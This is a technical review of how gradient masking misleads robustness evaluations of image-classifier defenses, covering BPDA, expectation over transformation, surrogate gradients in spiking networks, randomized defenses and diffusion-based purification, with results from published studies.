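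On ImageNet, the best of these transformations kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack Guo and co-authors tried, with a perturbation about 1% as large as the image in the ℓ₂ norm. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result and then bypassed all five transformations. Even against the strongest transformation, their attack made the network assign every image to the chosen wrong class. Their paper gives the perturbation size as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. Only the smaller figure can be right, because pixel values are at most 1, so a 1% perturbation has a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01.

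The identity function only crudely approximates JPEG compression, which removes part of any perturbation, especially its fine detail. The attack can still make progress because each forward pass runs the real compression, so the next gradient is taken at an image that keeps only the surviving part of the perturbation. Over many steps, these surviving parts can add up. Quilting is even harder to approximate with a smooth function, because every patch of its output comes from a clean image and the attacker can influence only which patches the defense picks. The identity was still a good enough approximation for the attack to work.

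### When the replacement goes wrong

A sufficiently small step along a true, nonzero gradient is guaranteed to raise the loss, but a BPDA step is not, because BPDA combines the real network's activations with another function's derivative. As Dhillon and Carlini note, the result is the gradient of neither the real network nor the approximate one. Each step is less accurate, and the attack often needs more steps.

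BPDA can also weaken an attack. Dhillon and Carlini warn against treating it as a "magic black-box", because in many cases it makes attacks less effective unless applied very carefully. A BPDA attack may therefore fail only because the stand-in was bad. The evaluation of a later defense, Sabre, was flawed partly because it misused BPDA.

Dhillon and Carlini's own attack on stochastic activation pruning shows one way to find a good substitute gradient. Against the correct version of this defense, the 2018 attack reached its target class on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. The unpruned network's gradient was evidently more useful for the attack, so Dhillon and Carlini kept the pruning in the forward pass and left it out of the backward pass, which broke the defense.

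### Spiking neural networks

The neurons of a spiking neural network send each other brief pulses, or spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Such networks can use very little energy on specialized chips, and some researchers also credit them with a natural resistance to adversarial examples. A typical neuron has a membrane potential v, which it updates at each time step t:

v(t) = λ · v(t − 1) + W · o(t)

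Here o(t) is the vector of zeros and ones from the previous layer, W contains the weights, and λ sets how much of the old potential remains. The neuron fires a spike when its potential v reaches a threshold V, and v then returns to zero. The output is therefore a step function of the potential, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

Nobody added this step as a defense, and training needs a derivative as much as an attack does. Researchers therefore train these networks with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass uses the real step, and the backward pass replaces its derivative with a bump centred on the threshold. One common choice is a triangle of width γ on either side:

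(1/γ²) · max( 0, γ − |v − V| )

An attack that uses a surrogate gradient applies BPDA at every neuron and every time step, replacing the missing derivative with an approximate one. The table shows the triangular surrogate's values for three widths.

| Distance from the threshold | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

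The narrow triangle gives zero weight to every neuron that is not close to firing, so most of the gradient vanishes. The wide one gives almost the same weight to a neuron that a small change could switch and to one five times as far from firing. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls the second fault gradient mismatch, because the gradient no longer reflects how the loss changes. Errors of either kind pass back through many layers and time steps to the image.

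An attacker who obtains a trained network may not know which surrogate was used to train it, because the network runs without one. Even an attacker who knows the surrogate and reuses it may get unreliable results, according to the same paper, because the designers chose it to adjust weights, not to find changes to an image.

### How much the surrogate matters

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured the effect by attacking the same two networks with 19 different replacements for the missing derivative, using FGSM with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both networks were spiking versions of VGG-16, an image classifier, with 90% of the connections removed. One was adversarially trained from scratch. The other took its weights from an adversarially trained non-spiking network and was then adversarially trained further.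 The entries are accuracies in percent.

| Replacement for the derivative | Trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Triangle, γ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Triangle, γ = 1 (used in training) | 38.8 | 54.8 |
| Triangle, γ = 3 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| Best single choice (exponential) | 34.3 | 50.4 |
| Identity | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| All 19 combined | 27.8 | 41.1 |

With the identity as the surrogate, the first network would seem almost immune to attack, with a robust accuracy of 85.8%. The best surrogate lowers this to 34.3% with the same attack and bound. The identity worked for JPEG compression because a compressed image resembles the original, but a spiking neuron turns any potential into 0 or 1, so its output doesn't resemble its input in the same way.

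The surrogate used in training works fairly well for attacks, but it is not the best choice. Several studies of spiking networks have used only this surrogate, and doing so in these experiments would have overstated robust accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points compared with using all 19. Part of that gap arises because 19 surrogates give an attacker 19 attempts at each image, which would help even if all the surrogates were equally good. Comparing single surrogates removes this advantage, and the exponential surrogate still beats the training surrogate by more than four points on both networks.

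Even the height of the bump matters. Schmolli and colleagues tried exponential surrogates that differed only by a constant factor, and in one case accuracy on the first network changed from 68.1% to 78.2%. A constant factor would not change the gradient's sign if every path through the network contained the same number of neurons. But a spike also resets its neuron's potential, which adds longer paths through time, and a taller bump gives these more weight. This probably explains the difference.

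The combined attack also outperformed an attack designed for spiking networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The specialized attack left the converted network with 15.7% accuracy at ε = 4/255 after ten steps. Using all the surrogates together reduced accuracy to 14.7% in one step and to 9.2% in ten.

Some of the robustness appears to be real. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest gradient attack with all the surrogates reduced accuracy to 21.1% for the converted network and 8.8% for the one trained from scratch. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, left them at 36.3% and 32.2% after 5,000 queries. This weaker result would be expected if the combined gradients were informative. Increasing PGD steps from 7 to 40 on a less sparse network lowered its accuracy only from 28.9% to 25.4%. A twentieth surrogate might still lower these figures.

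### Fitting the surrogate to the network

Instead of trying many surrogates, an attacker can derive one from the network under attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* starts from the effect of a random change in a neuron's potential. If the change follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that the neuron fires rises smoothly with v, and the slope of that rise is

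( 1 / (σ√(2π)) ) · exp( −(v − V)² / (2σ²) )

The paper sets σ to the standard deviation of the running network's membrane potentials. The bump is therefore wider where the potentials vary more, because a larger range of neurons could plausibly switch.

Most neurons are silent at any given time, so most potentials lie below the threshold. A centred bump would therefore direct the attack mainly at making silent neurons fire. The paper shifts the bump upwards by half of σ to also give weight to neurons that the attacker could silence. On ImageNet, the attack had a 100% success rate without knowledge of the surrogate used in training.

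Spiking networks often process recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, an attack can't directly apply a small gradient step such as adding 0.01. The paper's second attack uses the gradient only to shortlist pixels, flips them, and measures how much the loss changes. It then undoes the unnecessary flips. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 82% of recordings by changing 0.24% of the pixels. Checking the gradient against measured changes in the loss makes the attack less dependent on the surrogate.

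### Robust networks or bad surrogates

If measured robustness depends on the surrogate, any explanation of that robustness may depend on it too. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found many zero entries in the input gradients of SEW-ResNet, a spiking network, and presented this sparsity as a source of real robustness. It drew on an earlier theoretical result that the advantage of an adversarial perturbation over a random one grows with the number of non-zero entries in the gradient. It also measured the size of the gradients to rule out masking.

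That check is weak. In the masked network that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary one. The paper itself attributes the sparsity partly to the surrogate, which an attacker can change, so zeros that come from the surrogate are a property of the attack rather than the network. A saturated network can also have a sparse gradient without being robust. A better test would be to attack the network using other surrogates and see whether it stays robust.

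Bad gradients can also come from a training method that never computes true ones. In some forms of local learning, each layer receives its error signal through a fixed random matrix instead of through the network's own weights, as in ordinary training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks using these locally computed gradients can be ineffective. It proposes a hybrid attack that computes ordinary surrogate gradients on a stand-in spiking network and uses them in FGSM or PGD.

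The paper classifies this as a new kind of obfuscation, outside the three types in the 2018 study. But the study's definition of shattered gradients includes incorrect gradients, and a signal from a random matrix is not the gradient of the network's loss. One could equally call this a badly set-up attack, since an attacker doesn't have to use the training method's error signal.

### A disputed case: an object detector

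A common warning sign of masking is that a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, report such a case but argue that masking is not the cause. They attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that draws labelled boxes around objects in photographs. The attack lowers the sum of the detector's confidence scores, using perturbations limited to ε = 8/255. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.528 without an attack.

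| Attack | Detections removed (%) | Loss of mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 29.0 | 92.0 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, 100 steps | 89.0 | 89.4 |

Under the weaker attack, the detector still drew most of its boxes, but nearly all of them were wrong. The stronger attack mostly made the boxes disappear, and accuracy was slightly higher than under the weaker attack.

Kang and Baek give three reasons for trusting the gradients. Perturbations from other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, but if its gradients were masked, these would be expected to work better than perturbations from its own gradient. The number of detections removed rose with the number of steps. An attack that also disturbs the membrane potentials raised the loss of mAP to 94.4% on EMS-YOLO but changed it by at most half a percentage point on three other spiking detectors. They conclude that the reversal is a property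 of the detector itself and that their experiments rule out other explanations, including the type of surrogate.

The third reason is weak, because a partly masked gradient could also produce a gain of 2.4 points. The first is only moderately strong, since transfer often fails between very different networks. But the reversal in mAP needs no special explanation. The two attacks left mAP at 0.042 and 0.056, while the detector's accuracy without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Neither attack was designed to lower mAP directly. The stronger one was far better at removing detections, which is much closer to what they were designed to do.

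Another set of their results looks more like masking. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of detections at ε = 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and only 29.0% at 8/255. Every change permitted at 2/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so a good attack should not do so much worse with the larger bound. Removing detections is not quite the same as lowering the sum of the confidence scores, but a drop this large suggests that ten-step PGD was optimizing badly. Its step size grew with the bound, reaching 2/255 at the largest bound, and may have been too large for a surrogate gradient to guide the attack.

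Kang and Baek did not run the full AutoAttack or any query-based attack, and the effect appeared in only one of the four spiking detectors they tested, so their results don't establish whether the gradient is partly masked. If it is, the masking hides very little of the detector's vulnerability, because both attacks removed about nine-tenths of its accuracy.

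## Randomized defenses: averaging out the noise

A randomized defense may have usable derivatives, but they change every time it runs because, for example, it resizes the image by a random amount or switches off randomly chosen neurons. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for one draw of the random values, but the defense will use a different draw to classify the finished adversarial example. Part of the gradient would raise the loss under most draws, and the rest is specific to the draw it came from. If the attacker averages the gradients from many draws, the draw-specific part largely cancels out.

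### The gradient of an average

Suppose the defense applies a random transformation t to the image x before the classifier f sees it. The attacker can't choose t, so the sensible goal is a high average loss over all possible draws. This average is a weighted sum with one term per draw. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, provided that the weights do not depend on the image. The attacker can estimate it from k draws:

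∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker samples the defense's randomness k times at each PGD step, averages the resulting gradients and uses the sign of the average.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the camera angle, lighting and printer introduce randomness. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same averaging works when a defense adds the randomness.

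For example, suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the average loss with a slope of 1, but the slope varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging k draws divides the standard deviation by √k. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the attacker gets the sign right this often:

| Draws averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Correct sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 |
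| 10 | 3.2 | 62 |
| 100 | 1 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 99.9 |

With one draw, the attacker guesses the direction little better than a coin toss. But PGD takes many steps, which also averages out the noise. If the slope stays about the same, 101 small steps with one fresh draw each have about a 79% chance of moving the pixel in the right direction overall. That is nearly as good as a single step that averages 100 draws.

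### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that needs no retraining. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position in a black square of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an ensemble adversarially trained network, the defense came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

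They tested it with three kinds of attacker. The first ignored the randomization, the second computed the attack for one fixed pattern, and the third for 21 fixed patterns together. The table shows the percentage of images that the randomized Inception v3 still classified correctly.

| Attack | Randomization ignored | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
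| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

The single-step attack did better than the many-step Carlini-Wagner attack. This is often a sign of masking, but the comparison is not quite fair because Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that works. A clearer sign is that Carlini-Wagner examples made for 21 patterns reduced accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns but only to 62.9% on new random ones. The attack had overfitted to the patterns it used, and increasing their number from one to 21 had already made it much stronger.

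An attacker can average over a sample of patterns instead of computing all 12,528, which Xie and colleagues had ruled out. As in an opinion poll, the precision of an average depends on the sample's size and variation, and hardly at all on the size of the population. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps, drawing 30 new patterns at each step. With a slightly smaller bound of 0.031, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the network assigned every image to the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

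### Stochastic activation pruning: a break that needed repair

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. They took the idea from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows the strategy may do best to choose moves at random. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) works on the outputs h of each layer of an already trained network:

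1. Give each neuron j a probability proportional to the size of its output, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|.
2. Draw r neurons with these probabilities, allowing repeats. Neuron j comes up at least once with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r.
3. Set every neuron that did not come up to zero, and divide the output of each remaining neuron by its qⱼ.

The division keeps each neuron's average output at hⱼ. The recommended r is the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 1,000, a neuron with an average-sized output survives 63% of the time. A neuron with a tenth of that output survives about 10% of the time, and when it does, its output is multiplied by about ten.

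Dhillon and colleagues attacked SAP on CIFAR-10 with four gradient steps and a perturbation bound of 4/255, averaging ten draws at each step, and accuracy remained at 76.7%. When they computed the attack on the network without pruning and transferred it to SAP, accuracy fell to 50.8%. They attributed the difference to attacks on SAP being noisier and needing more computation. That is probably true, but it also means that the 76.7% was little evidence of the defense's robustness.

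In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step, but ran 500 steps. They first had to correct a numerical fault, because dividing by values of q close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They criticized the original evaluation for using only one gradient step, although the published paper includes the four-step attack.

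These results came from the faulty re-implementation that Dhillon and Carlini corrected in 2020. It used a single pass, whereas the corrected version averages 100, and Carlini had doubled r to compensate. An average neuron therefore survived 86% of the time instead of 63%, so each pass was also less random than it should have been.

The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. Dhillon and Carlini then tested for masking using the same kind of transfer test as in the original paper. The BPDA attack that finally worked took its gradient from the unpruned network.

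They explain that SAP behaves much like the network underneath it while making the optimization harder. A more specific reason why averaging was not enough may be that EOT assumes the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image, but in SAP they do. For a weakly active neuron, q is roughly r · p, so its output after the division is roughly the layer's total output divided by r, regardless of the neuron's own output. If the neuron becomes more active, it survives more often, but the gradient of a single draw does not include this effect, so averaging such gradients does not recover it.

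By this reasoning, an attack that differentiates through q would get only about 42% of the correct derivative for an average neuron, compared with 69% when r is doubled. The unpruned network's gradient does not have this bias, because pruning leaves each neuron's average output unchanged. The erratum does not describe how the attack's code handled q, so this is only a possible explanation.

A claimed break can be wrong, and later work can repeat the error even after it has been corrected. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report breaking SAP on every image with a single draw per step, but according to the appendix they used the 2018 study's setting. Their result is therefore probably weak evidence about the correct version of SAP.

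The signs of masking raised suspicion and also helped in finding a better attack. The successful transfer led Dhillon and Carlini to a gradient that worked, and the original paper had contained the same clue two years earlier.

### How many draws are enough

The number of draws an attack needs depends on how much the gradient varies between them. Gao and colleagues re-ran attacks on five defenses that earlier studies had broken with EOT, this time with one draw per step. The attacks still succeeded on at least 96% of images, sometimes with more steps or smaller ones. Breaking random resizing and padding took 200 gradients per image, where the 2018 study had used 30,000. This suggests that these defenses were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD, except for SAP, where the test used the wrong version.

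Averaging helps when the noise is stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack reached its target class 34.8% of the time using one draw at each of 1,000 steps, and 40.3% using ten draws at each of 100 steps. They also found that single-draw attacks work better with small steps, presumably because each gradient is less reliable.

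Other studies found that extra draws stop helping at different points:

- In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), five draws made transfer attacks much stronger than one did, but ten added little and took far longer.
- *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) found little improvement beyond 16 draws. Even 32 could not match an attack that also averaged over nearby images.
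- In *DRIFT* (2025), going from five draws to 20 lowered a randomized defense's accuracy by about 19 percentage points at 8/255. The last doubling, from ten to 20, still accounted for 6.34 points.

A tester can therefore keep doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, but a plateau may only mean that something else is limiting the attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied defenses that apply a random series of changes such as blurring, rotation and added noise. They tuned one for maximum robustness and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255. The table gives accuracies in percent.

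| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Their attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

Their attack used a different loss and an optimizer better suited to noisy gradients, and they attributed its success to the lower variance of its gradients. On Imagenette, the standard EOT attack overstated robustness by more than 64 points. AutoAttack, a standard test, overstated it even more, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a strongly randomized defense is robust.

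Gradient-free attacks are not a reliable check either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that two such attacks do badly against randomized defenses, probably because random variation in the output hides the effect of a small change to the image. To attack a defense that randomly drops pixels and then reconstructs the image, the paper instead averaged the gradients from 40 random masks at each step.

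### Counting success against a random classifier

An adversarial example may fool a randomized classifier on some runs and not on others, so the attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success. The table shows the chance that an example counts as a success if it causes the same error in 30% or 70% of runs.

| Rule | Wrong in 30% of runs | Wrong in 70% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run | 30% | 70% |
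| Wrong in all of ten runs | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
| Wrong by majority vote over many runs | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Wrong at least once in ten runs | 97% | almost 100% |

Athalye and colleagues used the ten-out-of-ten rule to show that their attacks had not succeeded by luck. Under this rule, random resizing and padding still had 0.0% accuracy, and their version of SAP had less than 10%. The rule is a fair way to show that a defense is broken, but using it to measure robustness would greatly overstate how robust a defense is.

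The most suitable rule matches how the system will run. If a defense averages its outputs, as SAP does, the tester should judge the averaged output. *Stochastic Security* (2020) also uses averaging in the attack, taking the mean of the logits over several draws before computing the loss.

If the system answers from a single random draw and the attacker can try again, one error may be enough. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that if a classifier is right with probability p on each try, the chance that it is right on all N tries is p^N. They call this the Nag Factor. They tested it on randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Even with the usual 100 copies, it was less robust to repeated tries than a version that used the same noise every time.

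Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) re-tested saved adversarial examples from an earlier attack and found substantially higher robust accuracy than first reported. One likely cause is that the attack stopped at the first error. If a classifier gets an image wrong in 1% of runs, an attack that checks it once per step has a 63% chance of finding an error within 100 steps, even if its perturbation does nothing. The measured robust accuracy of a random classifier is therefore not always an upper bound, so testers should check finished examples on new random draws.

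### Whether randomness itself protects

Gao and colleagues argue that random transformations appear to add robustness mainly by making the classifier less accurate. They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, drawn from normal distributions with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier labels each number by its sign, and the attacker may move each number by up to 1. The defense adds a random value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer can then move the decision boundary to account for the shift. The last column is the product of the two before it.

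| Classifier | Correct without attack (%) | Of these, still correct under attack (%) | Correct under attack, of all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Random value added | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Random value added, boundary moved | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |

The defense doesn't change the share of all inputs that withstand the attack. It seems to help in the middle column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because it gets more inputs wrong before the attack starts and that column excludes them. The apparent benefit is smaller once the designer has adapted the classifier to the defense. With a smaller bound, the random value would even lower the last column.

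Their experiments show a similar pattern. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to CIFAR-10 images, a targeted attack succeeded 1.1% of the time, but the classifier correctly classified only 14.7% of clean images. After training on noisy images, it correctly classified 77.9%, and the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues tested more directly whether randomness helps by giving three defenses the same noise on every run. Randomized smoothing was as robust as before once it used about five noisy copies, and a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model behaved almost the same with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The robustness of a third defense, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67%. They concluded that most of this defense's robustness comes from the cleaning. The 21-point drop may mean that fresh noise really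 helps, since a fixed pattern is easier to attack, or that fresh noise was masking the gradient, since fixed noise gives the attacker an exact one.

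## PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and diffusion purification: gradients through long computations

Purification means cleaning an image with a generative model before classifying it. Many purifiers are random, so attackers have to average over draws. Attackers also have to pass the gradient back through many cleaning steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both examined in the 2018 study, work this way, as do the diffusion purifiers that have largely replaced them.

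All of these defenses, like the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, assume that adversarial perturbations push images off the data manifold, the surface near which natural images lie. If so, a model that has learned what natural images look like should be able to move the perturbed images back. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to choose an attack to train against.

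### What a long loop does to a gradient

A gradient can vanish or explode even if each step changes it only slightly. Over 100 steps, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step shrinks it to 0.000027 of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.1 makes it grow to nearly 14,000 times its original size.

PGD can still work when the gradient shrinks this much, because it uses only the gradient's sign and a computer can easily represent 0.000027. But with 3,072 steps, one for each value in a small colour image, the factors would be about 10⁻¹⁴¹ and 10¹²⁷, which are both outside the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

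A growing gradient misleads the attacker long before it overflows. If the slope stayed at 14,000, changing the input by the permitted 0.031 would change the output by more than 400, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The slope must therefore change within a tiny fraction of that distance, and an ordinary PGD step goes far past the region where that slope is accurate.

### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (2017) cleans an image with PixelCNN, a network that predicts how probable each value of a pixel is, given the pixels before it. The defense goes through the image row by row. For each colour value, it picks the most probable value within a set distance of the original, then uses that choice to predict the next one. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 such choices.

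PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed attacks on the whole system on the grounds that the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. Picking the most probable value also hinders gradient-based attacks, since a small change in the input usually leaves the choice unchanged. PixelDefend could therefore also count as shattered gradients.

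Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the loop by using BPDA with the identity function. The identity is a good approximation because PixelDefend never moves a value further than the set distance. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 95% for the undefended classifier on clean images. Putting PixelDefend in front of a PGD-trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust. They used PixelCNN++, a later version of the generative model, so the 9% is for a close variant of the defense.

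### Defense-GAN and reparameterization

Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, the defense uses gradient descent from several random starts to search for the z that brings G(z) closest to x. It then classifies G(z) instead of x.

Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the Carlini-Wagner attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. As with the dimensionality detector, the failure of an unlimited attack suggested that the gradient was unusable.

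Athalye and colleagues proposed reparameterization for such cases. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The attacker then sets x = h(z) and searches over z. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the attacker can leave the purifier g out of the calculation and differentiate through h only once.

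For example, suppose all natural data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the purifier moves any point to the nearest point on the circle in many small steps. The classifier labels points to the right of the centre "right" and all others "left". The original input is on the circle at 80°, just right of the top, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2. With h(z) = (cos z, sin z), the attacker only has to adjust the angle z. At 91°, the point is 0.19 away from the original, the purifier leaves it unchanged, and the classifier labels it "left".

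For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself. The attack minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes the desired error. On MNIST, this found an adversarial example for every image, in under a minute each. The average Euclidean size of the change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist on the generator's own manifold, and a perfect projection onto that manifold would leave them untouched.

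The real defense does not project perfectly. Its search often ends at a different z, which moves the image away from the adversarial example, so the condition g(h(z)) = h(z) fails. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defense using BPDA with the identity, as they had with PixelDefend. The attack succeeded on 45% of images with changes of up to about 4, which they report as 0.0051 after dividing by the number of pixels.

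The first attack refutes the reasoning behind Defense-GAN, at least for this generator and dataset. The second leaves its practical robustness uncertain. The remaining 55% accuracy is only an upper bound, and the second attack used a crude approximation, because the closest digit the generator can produce may differ noticeably from the input. But its changes to the images were already large for MNIST, so the defense may also have made the attack harder. If so, the protection came from a search that fails to find the nearest image, and improving the search would expose the defense to the first attack.

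Defense-GAN did not work well on CIFAR-10, so there was no harder test. Andrew Ilyas and co-authors independently developed nearly the same defense, found the same weakness, and reported better results after adding adversarial training. The 2018 study did not test the version with adversarial training.

### DiffPure and the adjoint method

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and can generate an image by starting from pure noise. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and co-authors used one as a purifier, DiffPure. It first mixes the image with random noise:

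x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The constant α sets how much of the image remains. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the perturbation but not so strong that it hides what the picture shows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, which takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

Each denoising step runs a large neural network, and ordinary backpropagation stores every run's intermediate results in memory. Later researchers could backpropagate through at most 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics processor. To avoid this memory problem, Nie and co-authors used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a continuous process and computes its gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. With these gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, better than the adversarially trained networks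 of the time.

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver follows the equations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaces it with ordinary backpropagation through a surrogate process, which is short enough for this because it removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes the gradient on the shortened purifier and tests the resulting adversarial example on the full one.

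The table shows accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. In the last column, the attack uses ordinary backpropagation through either the defense itself or a surrogate. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers each step towards the original input, and ADP uses a related kind of model. DISCO is a network that predicts the clean colours of an image.

| Defense | Earlier gradient | Accuracy with earlier gradient | Accuracy with backpropagation |
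|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2 | 0.0 |

The poor gradients had also hidden the fact that steering makes GDMP less robust. Under BPDA, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% with either of two kinds of steering or with none. Under the surrogate attack, it scored 38.4% without steering and as low as 6.9% with it. Steering keeps the purified image close to the input, which presumably also preserves the perturbation.

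The clearest evidence against the adjoint method comes from SODEF, a defense with a differential equation inside the classifier. SODEF is small enough to compute exact gradients, so the comparison doesn't need a surrogate. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with exact ones. The same classifier without SODEF scored 53.7%, so SODEF lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, although adjoint gradients made it appear to raise accuracy by 4.1.

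Lee and Kim also proposed a defense that purifies an image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy was 88.4% under BPDA, 70.5% under AutoAttack and 55.8% under PGD with EOT. Its accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack was 89.4%, so a tester who relied on that attack to reveal masking would have missed the problem. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 66.0% accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, their defense did slightly better than adversarial training (42.2% against 39.1%), although the attack on it used only 20 steps instead of 200.

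### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Checkpointing, which Tianqi Chen and co-authors introduced in 2016 for training deep networks, gives exact gradients by doing some of the computation twice:

1. Run the purifier forward and save only the image after each step, along with the random numbers used.
2. Recompute the last step from its saved starting image, this time keeping all intermediate results.
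3. Pass the gradient back through this one step and discard the intermediate results.
4. Do the same for the step before, and continue until the gradient reaches the input.

The computer then needs to store the intermediate results of only one step at a time, but it has to do about one extra forward run. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a similar method, working back through the purifier one segment at a time.

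The gradient is exact only if each recomputed step matches the original. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier attack code and found several errors:

- **Mismatched times.** The denoising network needs to know how far the process has got. A widely used software library stores this time in a different numerical format from the checkpointing code, so the two round it differently. The discrepancies are minute but accumulate. At DiffPure's usual settings, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself.
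- **Missing paths.** In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the image to be cleaned and as the target that steers each step. Earlier code ignored the second route. Including it requires derivatives of derivatives, which the software does not keep by default.
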